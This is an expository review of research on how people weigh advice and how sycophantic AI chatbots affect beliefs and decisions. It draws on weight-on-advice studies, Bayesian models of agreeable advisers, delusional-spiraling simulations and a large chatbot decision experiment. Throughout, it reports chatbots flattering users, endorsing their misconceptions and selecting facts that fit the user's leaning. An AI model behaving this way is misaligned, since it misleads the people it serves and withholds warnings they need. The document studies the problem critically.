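Her 0.3 is typical. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. They add that 50% would generally be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate, because independent estimates often err in opposite directions and averaging them cancels some of the error. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this underweighting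 of other people's opinions egocentric discounting, and *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in this area. People combine the two estimates in only some cases, so many may move much more or much less than the 30% average. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, showed people two, four or eight opinions at once and found that they greatly discounted those far from their own.

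Egocentric discounting limits the harm that a missing objection can do. If the car is worth £5,000, the mechanic's frank opinion reduced the nurse's error from £1,000 to £700. An assistant that repeated her own £6,000 estimate would have left the error at £1,000. The agreeable assistant would therefore have left her estimate £300 further off than the mechanic did, rather than £1,000, because she disregarded most of the mechanic's correction. The effect on whether she buys the car is less predictable, because a partial change of mind may make no difference or may be just enough to make her walk away.

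The weight on advice can't measure this loss. When the adviser's estimate equals the judge's, the formula divides zero by zero and, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, has no defined value. It can also give extreme values when the two estimates are close. If the assistant had said £5,990 and the nurse had settled on £5,950, her weight on advice would be 5, and researchers often cut values above 1 down to 1. An average weight on advice is therefore almost no use for studying advisers who agree. Researchers have to look for any effect elsewhere, such as in how confident the nurse feels or whether she still pays for an inspection.

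### Agreement that adds confidence but no information

In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked participants to estimate the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt or a bowl of cooked rice and to say how sure they were. Participants then saw three other people's estimates, could revise their own, rated their confidence again and could bet on being right. Accurate answers earned a bonus.

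On half the trials, the experimenters drew the three estimates at random from 100 estimates by earlier participants. On the other half, they picked the three closest to the participant's own first estimate. According to the extracts in Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, they disclosed the selection method each time in a heading on the screen.

Participants gave more accurate final answers after seeing randomly chosen estimates, but they were more confident after seeing estimates the experimenters had picked to resemble what they already thought. Only these matched estimates raised their confidence. Participants also bet on their answers more often after seeing them, 58% compared with 42%. Yaniv and colleagues (2008), who presented the work at a conference, called the result paradoxical because participants knew on every trial how the experimenters had chosen the estimates.

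The matched estimates contained very little information, because even someone who badly overestimated the yogurt would probably find three people in a hundred who had made a similar mistake. But matched advice didn't necessarily make anyone less accurate. It gave people little reason to change their own estimates, so they probably just missed the improvement that random estimates would have brought, as the nurse missed hers.

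An agreeable assistant is in some ways like the matched advisers, since its opinion depends partly on the user's. The nurse is worse off than the participants because she sees no heading that discloses this. But she is better off in that her assistant gave reasons, while the calorie advisers gave only numbers. One of those reasons, checking the service records, was new to her and useful. The chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested also raised a fair number of arguments against the user's leaning. Spurious consensus is a good model for the part of a reply that only repeats the user's view, but few replies do only that.

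In the more recent experiments from *How Convincing Is a Crowd*, people found a consensus more convincing when its sources were independent. The difference was quite small, though, so people seem to take independence into account but give it too little weight.

More confidence can matter even when nobody's opinion changes. Koriat (2018) describes earlier work in which disagreeing with a group creates tension and uncertainty, while agreeing with it makes people surer of their judgements. Psychologists generally assume that people are more likely to act on attitudes they hold strongly. A nurse who is fairly sure about the car may ask a mechanic to look at it, but may skip that check after becoming very sure.

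Asking for advice before forming a view might help. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel compared people who could make their own calorie estimate before seeing other people's with a "blindfold" group who could not. The blindfolded participants used the advice better, but they didn't realise this and, as Yaniv (2012) reports, were less confident than the others. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. A user with no leaning yet also gives an assistant nothing to agree with, but may end up feeling less sure than someone who asked for approval.

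### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Researchers studied it first in aviation and later in medicine. Rosbach and colleagues, drawing on work by Skitka and others, distinguish commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's wrong suggestion, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

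Commission errors are hard to count because a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as a machine might have reached it alone. In a 2012 review, Goddard and colleagues proposed counting only "negative consultations", in which wrong advice from the machine led someone to change a correct first judgement. They found rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7% among pathologists. They also cite a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera in which faulty decision-support systems made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

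These figures describe cases where a machine's error replaces a person's correct judgement. A validating assistant instead fails to correct the person's own error. This can't count as a negative consultation, which requires the person to have been right at first. The table shows what each standard measure can detect.

| Person's first view | Adviser's reply | Likely result | Does weight on advice register it? | Is it a negative consultation? |
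|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | Right answer, more confidence | No | No |
| Right | Wrongly disagrees | May give up the right answer | Yes | Yes, if the person gives way |
| Wrong | Rightly disagrees | May correct the error | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Agrees | Error survives, perhaps with more confidence | No | No |

Neither measure captures false reassurance, the bottom row. A study could find that people hardly ever abandoned a correct answer and still miss every case in which the assistant approved a mistake. The 6% to 11% range therefore can't be used to estimate how often agreeable assistants do harm, and the true rate could be higher or lower. To count false reassurance, researchers need to know what people would have decided after hearing a frank answer.

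Research on omission errors is more relevant. If the nurse treats the assistant as a check on her plan, she may take its silence about the gearbox to mean there is nothing to worry about. The cause differs somewhat from the classic case, in which a cockpit warning system stays silent because it has failed to detect the fault. The nurse's assistant might well have mentioned the dealer's warranty if she had been leaning towards the dealer. In either case, a person who has stopped looking for problems will miss the problem.

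The findings about inexperience probably apply to agreeable assistants too. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision-support system disagreed with them. In their own experiment, more experienced pathologists depended less on the AI. Beginners are also vulnerable to an agreeable assistant because they start with more mistakes for it to approve and can think of fewer objections themselves.

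Self-confidence doesn't protect people from an assistant that shares their opinion, so the older automation research could mislead here. In that research, people who trust their own judgement more than the machine's tend to rely on it less, which protects them when the machine is wrong. With an agreeable assistant, confident users may even be at greater risk, since stating a plan firmly gives the assistant a clearer leaning to follow, though none of the automation research tested this.

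### Questions that invite a yes

People also look for agreement without help from a machine. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, which they had to discover by proposing other triples. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, use the task to explain how mistaken beliefs persist. Someone who suspected the rule was "increasing even numbers" would typically propose 8-10-12 and learn that it fitted. The true rule was "increasing numbers", so proposing 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, but people overwhelmingly tested triples they expected to fit.

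Klayman and Ha, who called this the positive test strategy in 1987, argued that it isn't irrational in itself. When what a person is looking for is rare, testing likely examples is close to the best way to search. A person with an allergy learns more from trying the two foods she suspects than from trying all the foods she doesn't. The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, as in Wason's task, because every test then comes back positive and the person takes each result as support for the guess.

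Wason's participants misled themselves even though the answers they received were accurate. People can mislead themselves in a similar way when they search online. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people who wanted to learn about caffeine typed narrow queries such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". The search engine returned matching pages, and people neither recognised that their queries were one-sided nor corrected for it.

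The nurse did much the same when she asked whether buying from a colleague "sounds sensible". An adviser can make up for a question like that by answering the one she should have asked, roughly as a frank friend would. An assistant can do this more easily than a search engine, because it writes its answer from scratch and can bring up the gearbox unprompted. But if it leans towards agreeing with her, it further filters evidence that her question has already filtered. Batista and Griffiths tested something close to this in their version of Wason's task, in which few people working with an ordinary chatbot found the rule.

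When people have a choice, they moderately prefer information that agrees with them. *Feeling validated versus being correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of experiments that offered participants both information that supported their existing attitudes, beliefs or behaviour and information that challenged them. Participants preferred the supporting information by 0.36 standard deviations. In a press release from the Illinois News Bureau, Albarracín said people were willing to seek out opposing views about one time in three.

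The size of the preference depended on how much people wanted to feel that their existing view was right (defence) and how much they wanted to reach the correct answer (accuracy). These motives may explain why users welcomed validation in only some of the experiments described earlier. According to the press release, people who were unsure of their views were more resistant to opposing ones. If so, the users who most need to hear an objection may be among the least likely to ask for one.

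These experiments showed people that both kinds of information were available. A user reading a single reply doesn't know what the assistant left out, so even in the one case in three where she would have looked at the other side, she may find less of it than she expects. But people who do their own research might well choose information at least as one-sided as the assistant's.

### Do users notice?

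Over-agreement would matter less if people recognised it and allowed for it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to find faults in two machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. One chatbot endorsed the students' misconceptions and the other usually corrected them. Students did significantly worse with the endorsing chatbot, but rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

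Afterwards the researchers asked whether the students had noticed any difference between the chatbots. Seven described one related to sycophancy, such as how readily the chatbot agreed. Five mentioned something else, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations, and the other 12, half the group, had noticed nothing. Bo and colleagues report that 71% failed to notice sycophancy, a figure that includes the five who noticed a different kind of difference. The students did sense some consequences, as they gave the correcting chatbot higher marks for suggesting alternative ideas and felt that they had improved the program more with it.

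Knowing that chatbots can be sycophantic didn't guarantee that students would notice it. Half of the students recalled everyday chatbots changing their answers to agree with them. One said agreement made them suspicious and they would "rather have the chatbot be rude". The same student failed to identify sycophancy in the experiment, and blamed their poor result with the agreeable chatbot on their own uninformed questions. The study was small, with short sessions and a demanding task, and the researchers had deliberately made one chatbot very agreeable. Milder validation should be harder to notice, although people who use an assistant every day have many more chances to see the pattern.

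Some people do notice when an assistant is being sycophantic. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. The simplest clue people mentioned was gushing praise, such as replies that opened with "Perfect" or "Fantastic". Others compared ChatGPT's answer with another assistant's or with a book, or noticed that it changed its position when they reworded a question. One person building a start-up gave it deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported them all.

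Most of these methods take effort or prior knowledge, and people have little reason to bother when an answer seems reasonable. Looking for gushing praise is easy but wouldn't have helped the nurse, whose assistant was polite and measured. People who notice sycophancy also don't always object to it. By a rough count based on word lists, about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour, slightly more than expressed serious concern. Some people who were isolated or had been through trauma valued the affirmation.

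Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, cite the study by Noshin and colleagues as evidence that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. The study can't support that claim, because Noshin and colleagues found their material by searching for words related to sycophancy and so mostly heard from people who had already noticed it. Their sample can't show how many others had not.

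Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognise replies in which a model had reversed its usual opinion to suit the user. Given one sycophantic and one ordinary reply, the best detector would on average have picked out the sycophantic one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The detectors saw only the reply, and the researchers had told the models not to mention the user's preference, which removed the most obvious clues. Users have more to go on because they know what they asked. But if software trained on thousands of examples does only this well, users can hardly be blamed for being unable to judge from a single answer.

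Ratings from a larger group fit the idea that people don't react to extra agreement, whether or not they notice it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of the same model, which they used to discuss policy questions or get feedback on an email. One was the ordinary version with no special instructions, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one put accuracy ahead of agreement. In a separate test where a simulated user kept disputing the model's answers, the ordinary version was accurate 60% of the time and the most sycophantic one 9%. Yet people's ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic versions did not differ significantly for respect, trustworthiness or satisfaction. With roughly 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed a modest difference.

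People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. In the policy discussions, it was no more likely than the others to change anyone's opinion, but people who talked to it were more likely than those who talked to the ordinary version to end up less confident.

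## Can agreement mislead someone who reasons well?

Many people in these experiments made avoidable mistakes, such as gaining confidence from opinions they knew the experimenters had picked to match their own. A careful reasoner should do better. Researchers can check how much better by using probability theory to model someone who draws the best possible conclusion from whatever she hears, then calculating how an agreeable adviser affects her beliefs.

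### What a yes is worth

Suppose 60% of the plans people bring to an adviser are sound. Adviser A approves 90% of the sound plans and 30% of the unsound ones. Adviser B is more agreeable and approves 95% of the sound plans and 70% of the unsound ones.

| Out of 1,000 plans | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans approved | 540 | 570 |
| Unsound plans approved | 120 | 280 |
| Sound plans flagged | 60 | 30 |
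| Unsound plans flagged | 280 | 120 |
| Chance that a plan is sound after a yes | 82% | 67% |
| Chance that a plan is unsound after a no | 82% | 80% |

A yes from A raises the chance that a plan is sound from 60% to 82%, while a yes from B raises it only to 67%. Someone who trusts B's yes as much as A's will therefore be overconfident by 15 percentage points. She can correct for this if she knows B's habits, but she will still miss warnings that A would have given. A flags 280 of the 400 unsound plans and B only 120, and she can't tell from how often B approves bad plans whether hers is one of them. B's objections are still worth heeding, because they are almost as reliable as A's.

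B is never the better adviser for someone who knows how both behave. One could reproduce B's answers by randomly changing 57.5% of A's noes to yeses and just under 1% of its yeses to noes. A theorem the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s implies that nobody can make better decisions, on average, with answers scrambled this way than with the originals.

Whether B is better than no adviser depends on how much a sound plan gains and an unsound plan loses. If each amount is one point, carrying out all 1,000 plans without advice gains 200 points. Following B gains 290 and following A gains 420, so the agreeable adviser helps, though less than the frank one.

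Now suppose an unsound plan loses three points. Going ahead makes sense only if the plan is more than 75% likely to be sound, so a person without advice should not go ahead, and scores zero. Following A gains 180 points. Someone who understands B doesn't go ahead either, because 67% isn't enough, so B doesn't help her. Someone who mistakes B for A goes ahead on every yes and loses 270 points, which is worse than having no adviser.

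### Evidence chosen to suit the user

Assistants usually give reasons and examples as well as a verdict. Batista and Griffiths modelled how a series of these reasons and examples would affect a Bayesian, someone who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes.

A person who reasons well starts with some evidence and several hypotheses that might explain it. She tells the assistant one of them, choosing likelier ones more often. An unbiased assistant ignores her choice and gives her an example drawn from the world. As examples accumulate, she settles on the hypothesis that best predicts them, which will be the true one if she has considered it. A sycophantic assistant instead gives her an example she would expect if her hypothesis were right. She doesn't know this, so she treats the example as independent evidence.

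Suppose 100 buyers each think a certain car is 60% likely to be reliable. A favourable fact about it has a probability of 0.8 if the car is reliable and 0.2 if it isn't. Sixty tell the assistant they think the car is reliable, and 40 say it isn't. The assistant gives a favourable fact to 48 of the 60 and to 8 of the 40. Those 56 now think the car is 86% likely to be reliable, and the other 44, who heard an unfavourable fact, think it is 27% likely.

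The average belief across all 100 buyers is still exactly 60%. This is because Bayes' rule divides by the overall probability p(d) that the user assigns to a piece of evidence d. Across users, the sycophantic assistant supplies each piece with exactly that probability, so the two cancel:

average new belief in h = Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) p(h) ÷ p(d)] = p(h)

The buyers have become more certain, but as a group they have learned nothing about the car, because its actual condition had no effect on the evidence they received. If the conversations continue, about 60 buyers gradually become sure that the car is reliable and about 40 become sure that it isn't, whatever its condition. This can happen even if none of them wishes to be right, because their only mistake is to assume that the evidence is a fair sample.

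### How much bias does it take?

In that model, all the evidence suits the user, which is far more bias than mild validation involves. Suppose instead that a share m of the evidence suits the user and the rest is honest. The likelihoods are still 0.8 and 0.2, and the user is wrong. Like the advisers A and B, this example is an illustration.

Each fact that favours the truth multiplies her odds on it by four, and each fact that favours her mistake divides them by four. Honest facts favour the truth 80% of the time, so on average the truth gains a lead of 0.6 facts for every honest one. Facts chosen to suit her favour the truth only 20% of the time, so it loses 0.6 for each of those. Combining the two gives:

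average gain for the truth per fact = 0.6(1 − m) − 0.6m = 0.6(1 − 2m)

Mild bias therefore slows her learning, and bias reverses it only when most of the evidence is chosen to suit her. If she starts out thinking the truth is 10% likely, the facts supporting it must outnumber those against it by two before she finds it more likely than not. That takes about 3 facts on average from an honest assistant, 6 when a fifth of the evidence is chosen to suit her, and 17 when two-fifths is. Few people will go through 17 facts about a used car, so slow learning can still matter a good deal.

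The threshold of one-half assumes that the assistant imitates the mixed evidence she would see if she were right. If the assistant instead chose only supporting facts for its biased share, her learning would reverse once that share passed 37.5%.

It is hard to say which side of the threshold real assistants are on. Conlon and Schwardmann found that 62% of considerations supported the user's leaning. If half of the users had been leaning the right way, that share would correspond to m = 0.4 in this model. But with weaker evidence, such as likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.3, it would imply m = 0.6, which is on the other side of the threshold. On average, participants in their study moved away from their initial leanings, which suggests that the bias was too weak to reverse learning, at least for economic choices.

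### An experiment with number rules

Batista and Griffiths tested their model with 557 people, using a version of Wason's 2-4-6 task in which the hidden rule required all three numbers to be even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that was supposed to fit the rule.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the chatbot. The confirming version showed sequences that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for someone who guessed "increases by 2". The disconfirming version showed sequences that contradicted the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third version took sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers. The default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose. The "agreeable" version had instructions to validate participants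 enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent.

| Version | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | not reported |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot. Most people in the random group still failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so they seem to have realised that their guess was wrong. Almost everyone with the default chatbot failed, and their confidence rose slightly. This supports the claim that examples chosen to fit a guess can make people surer without bringing them closer to the truth. Like the nurse's reply, the confirming examples were all accurate and misled people only through what they left out.

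The other comparisons are weaker. The confirming and disconfirming versions did not differ significantly in how many people found the rule, although this was one of the main predictions. People using the default chatbot did significantly worse than those using the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Batista and Griffiths describe the default and confirming versions as statistically equivalent, but they allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default chatbot's success rate.

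Participants with the agreeable chatbot did no worse than those with the default one, and did better on the raw figures. Praise itself may therefore matter less than which examples people see. The default chatbot may also have chosen poor examples for reasons unrelated to pleasing anyone. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have interpreted a stated guess as a request to verify it, or continued the pattern in the conversation.

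About 16% of the people who saw random sequences dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. If most of those who left were stuck, the 29.5% figure is somewhat too high, but that many dropouts could hardly explain a fivefold difference. All five groups used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the default one was worse than working alone. The task was also abstract, with little at stake.

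### Spiralling beliefs in ideal reasoners

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations to explain cases in which people became convinced of outlandish ideas after talking to a chatbot for weeks. The simulated user is deciding between two possibilities, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out giving each a 50% chance. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, picked at random with probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then gets two facts, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one of them to her.

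An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the claim is false. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations at each level. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral.

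With an impartial chatbot, this happens to fewer than 1% of users, because the misleading facts have to outnumber the true ones by 12. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, it happens to half. Even when only 10% of replies are sycophantic, the rate is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Chatbots that make random false claims also mislead users, but at every level they do so less often than sycophantic ones, so the agreement does harm beyond the falsehoods.

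A bias that only slows learning for the typical user can still increase the number of people who end up badly wrong. With these settings, a user who is firmly wrong drifts further from the truth, on average, once more than about one reply in six is sycophantic. Below that share, users usually still reach the truth, but more slowly, which leaves more time for an unlucky run of misleading facts to push someone past 99% confidence in the false belief.

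Limiting the chatbot to a choice between the two true facts made spiralling less common, but at 10% sycophancy it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. With the truthful chatbot, a user who was firmly wrong would, on average, drift further from the truth only if more than about 42% of replies were sycophantic.

These simulations show that a person can spiral even if her only reasoning error is trusting the source. They can't show how often this happens, since the simulated user gets information only from the chatbot, never from a doctor or a newspaper. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70% as a rough real-world rate of sycophancy, based on SycEval, a study in which users dispute a model's answers. But according to Batista and Griffiths, models there switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases, so the suggested rate is probably too high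 for this purpose.

### Does it help to know that the adviser flatters?

One could object that people learn who flatters them and make allowances. Someone who knows that her assistant approves nearly everything will give its approval little weight.

The example of adviser B shows one limit of this reply. Making allowances corrects a person's confidence but doesn't recover the missing warnings. A standard economic model of advice leads to a similar conclusion. According to *The Confidence Game* (2026), Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that advice becomes less informative as the interests of adviser and listener diverge, until it carries no information.

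*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) calculates how quickly advice loses detail as the adviser's interests diverge from the listener's. Suppose an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and always wants the listener to act as if it were slightly higher. If the adviser wants it to seem 0.01 higher, it can convey at most seven distinct messages. At 0.12, it can convey only two, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26". The listener knows about the bias and interprets each message correctly, so she isn't fooled, but she learns much less than the adviser knows. This model fits AI assistants only loosely, because it assumes an adviser who chooses words strategically and always pushes in the same direction, whereas an assistant's bias comes from training and leans toward each user's own view.

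Chandra and colleagues tested the reply more directly by simulating an informed user. She knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its claims, but has to work out from its responses how often it is being sycophantic. She spiralled much less often than the naive user. When 10% to 50% of responses were sycophantic, though, she still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and she stopped trusting the chatbot. Truthful flattery was harder to detect than invented claims, and misled her more often. Mild validation that relies on true statements is therefore close to the hardest kind of sycophancy to detect.

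If the informed user's assumptions about the chatbot are correct, though, probability theory implies that she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. An agreeable assistant probably harms someone this well informed mainly by failing to warn her, and less by making her certain of something false.

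Few people know their assistant that well, and a rational person who doesn't may trust it more when it flatters her. Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Media Bias and Reputation*, point out that a Bayesian who is unsure how good a source is will rate it more highly when it confirms what she expected. She thinks she is probably right, so she expects a competent source to agree with her more often than an incompetent one.

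Her conclusion depends on what she suspects. If she thought her adviser was equally likely to be A or B, a yes should make her slightly more suspicious, raising the chance of B from 50% to 56%, because B says yes more often. If she mainly worries that the assistant may be ignorant, the same yes should reassure her. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less slanting where people get independent evidence of the truth. A weather forecaster's customers get such evidence every day, but the nurse may wait months to find out about the gearbox.

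People also find it hard to correct for a source's selection of information, even when they know exactly how it selects. In an experiment in Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), participants estimated the average of six numbers, each between 50 and 150, and earned more for accuracy. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others only if there were fewer than three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

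In one round, participants who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100 and would be 70 on average, so the best estimate was 110, while ignoring the missing numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120. In a comparison group that saw a 70 in place of each missing number, the median was 110.

About a third of participants accounted almost fully for the missing numbers, and many of the rest just averaged the numbers they saw. Feedback after each round didn't help. An on-screen reminder to consider the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half, so Enke attributes much of it to participants never thinking of them.

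Some people who recognise flattery respond by asking for less advice. Among the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues, some stopped having conversations with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks. This protects them from unwarranted approval, but they also miss its objections, which can be useful. Adviser B's objections, for example, were right four times out of five.

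## Do people decide worse after talking to an agreeable assistant?

In theory, an agreeable adviser can leave people better or worse off than no adviser, so only experiments can show which happens. Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest experiment so far, and most specialists failed to predict its result.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults online in March 2026. The sample resembled the US population in sex and race but was somewhat younger and much better educated. Each participant completed ten tasks, picked at random from a set of 30. Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from a collection that Enke and colleagues had published in 2025, so they could not select ones likely to give a particular result.

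Seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill from a table of rates. The others depended on what people wanted or valued. Participants decided how much money to put into shares, how many dull counting jobs to take on at 25 cents each, and whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Most of the tasks involved real money, usually a few dollars, and the rest were hypothetical.

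For each task, participants read a description, answered two questions to show they had understood it, and said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide immediately, talk first to an ordinary chatbot, or talk first to a more sycophantic one. The ordinary chatbot's instructions aimed to imitate consumer products such as ChatGPT. The sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Everyone experienced each condition at least three times, so differences between people can't easily explain the results.

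The conversations lasted up to four minutes and typically contained about nine short messages. In one, a participant was leaning towards taking on more counting jobs. The ordinary chatbot agreed that this could raise their earnings, but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than people expect. When the participant asked how long a job would take, the chatbot suggested timing one first, and later estimated a minute or two. The participant signed up for ten jobs. Like the nurse's assistant, the chatbot initially supported what the user was leaning towards, but it also gave a warning and a useful estimate.

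### Did the chatbot push people further apart?

If an assistant encourages everyone in whatever direction they already favour, people who start on opposite sides should end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann call this polarisation. The term here means the difference between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other, and has nothing to do with politics.

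In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. Suppose that, without a chatbot, those who leaned towards generosity sent $2.00 on average and those who leaned against it sent $0.60, a gap of $1.40. The chatbot would have polarised choices if the averages after a chat were $2.20 and $0.40, a gap of $1.80, and made them less polarised if the averages were $1.90 and $0.70, a gap of $1.20.

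To combine tasks measured in dollars, hours and percentages, the researchers divided each choice by the standard deviation of choices among people who had no chat. They then estimated this equation:

choice = α + β₀ × LeanUp + β₁ × Chat × LeanUp + β₂ × Chat × LeanDown + error

LeanUp is 1 for people who leaned towards the higher option and 0 for everyone else, and LeanDown is the reverse. Chat is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot. The gap between the two sides without a chatbot is therefore β₀. The chatbot changes the average choice of those leaning up by β₁ and of those leaning down by β₂, so it changes the gap by:

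change in polarisation = β₁ − β₂

A positive number means that people moved apart, and a negative number means that they moved closer together.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change among people leaning up (β₁) | – | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change among people leaning down (β₂) | – | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap between the two sides | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change in the gap | – | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
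| Errors on tasks with a correct answer | – | −0.12 | Smaller reduction |
| Confidence in the decision | – | +0.12 to +0.14 | Larger increase |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, even though most of the arguments it offered supported the user's leaning. The more sycophantic version barely changed the gap. The margin of error for that change runs from a narrowing of about 0.10 standard deviations to a widening of about 0.04, so this version can't have widened the gap much on average. It was more sycophantic than any of the 54 other models the researchers tested.

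The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of those the change was at least marginally significant. It widened the gap by a marginally significant amount in only one task, where people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, chance alone could easily produce one such result. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between simple and complex ones.

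The 0.22 figure may be somewhat too high. Three tasks offered only two options, and almost any wavering there brings the two sides closer together. When the researchers replaced those choices with people's certainty about the better option, the overall effect fell to 0.13 but was still clearly in the same direction.

### Did people decide better?

People who move away from their initial leaning don't necessarily decide better, because some leaned the right way to begin with. Only the seven tasks with correct answers give direct evidence of decision quality. On these tasks, talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant improvement. Several of the tasks are essentially calculations, which language models do well. The nurse's question about the car has no formula, so the improvement may not carry over to decisions like hers.

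For the other 23 tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann rely on confidence. They asked participants how certain they were that their decision was close to the best one for them, and certainty rose after a chat. The researchers take this as a sign that the advice improved people's decisions, but confidence could also rise merely because someone agreed with them. Their own results make the researchers' interpretation hard to accept, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised confidence more than the ordinary one did but reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. In the calorie experiments described earlier, people also became surer after seeing opinions that contained almost no information.

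This combination of more confidence and less improvement is the closest the experiment comes to supporting the original worry. But the experiment ended when people made their choices, so it couldn't show whether the more confident ones would have skipped a second opinion or a mechanic's inspection.

### What the experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also described their experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict the result. Of these, 84.7% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices further apart. Only 10% expected it to bring choices together by as much as it did. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones, and economists and computer scientists were about equally wrong.

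Most of the experts who did predict that choices would move closer together thought this would happen because flattery would backfire, with a more sycophantic chatbot driving people further from their leanings. In the experiment, a more sycophantic chatbot left people closer to their leanings. Only six of the 249 experts predicted both that the chatbot would bring choices closer together and that its sycophancy would work against this effect.

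The forecasts matter because much of the concern about sycophancy depends on the same reasoning. The experts knew that assistants lean towards users and concluded that users' decisions would follow, but that conclusion was wrong for these 30 tasks.

### How information can outweigh agreement

The most likely explanation is that the arguments on each side did not have equal weight. A person who leans one way has usually already thought of the reasons for it and is more likely to have overlooked the reasons against it. An argument that is new to her can change her mind more than one she already knows.

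Suppose an assistant gives the nurse six reasons to buy the car and four reasons not to. If she has already thought of most of the reasons to buy, each might make her only one point keener, while each reason not to buy makes her two points less keen. She ends up two points less keen, although most of the reasons favoured buying. With eight reasons to buy and two not to, the same weights would leave her four points keener.

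The more sycophantic chatbot offered roughly that second mixture, with 77% of its arguments on the user's side, and had almost no net effect. In this simple model, an opposing argument would therefore carry a little over three times the weight of a supporting one. Real conversations also contain facts, questions and compliments, so this is only a rough illustration of how a reply can favour the user's side and still move her away from it.

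Conlon and Schwardmann suggest two other possible reasons. A little validation may make people more willing to listen to an objection, as research on persuasion has found. Users may also discount the flattery, as an employer discounts good grades from a school where everybody gets them. But participants who named sycophancy as a major concern about AI responded to the chatbot about the same as everyone else, which is weak evidence against the second reason.

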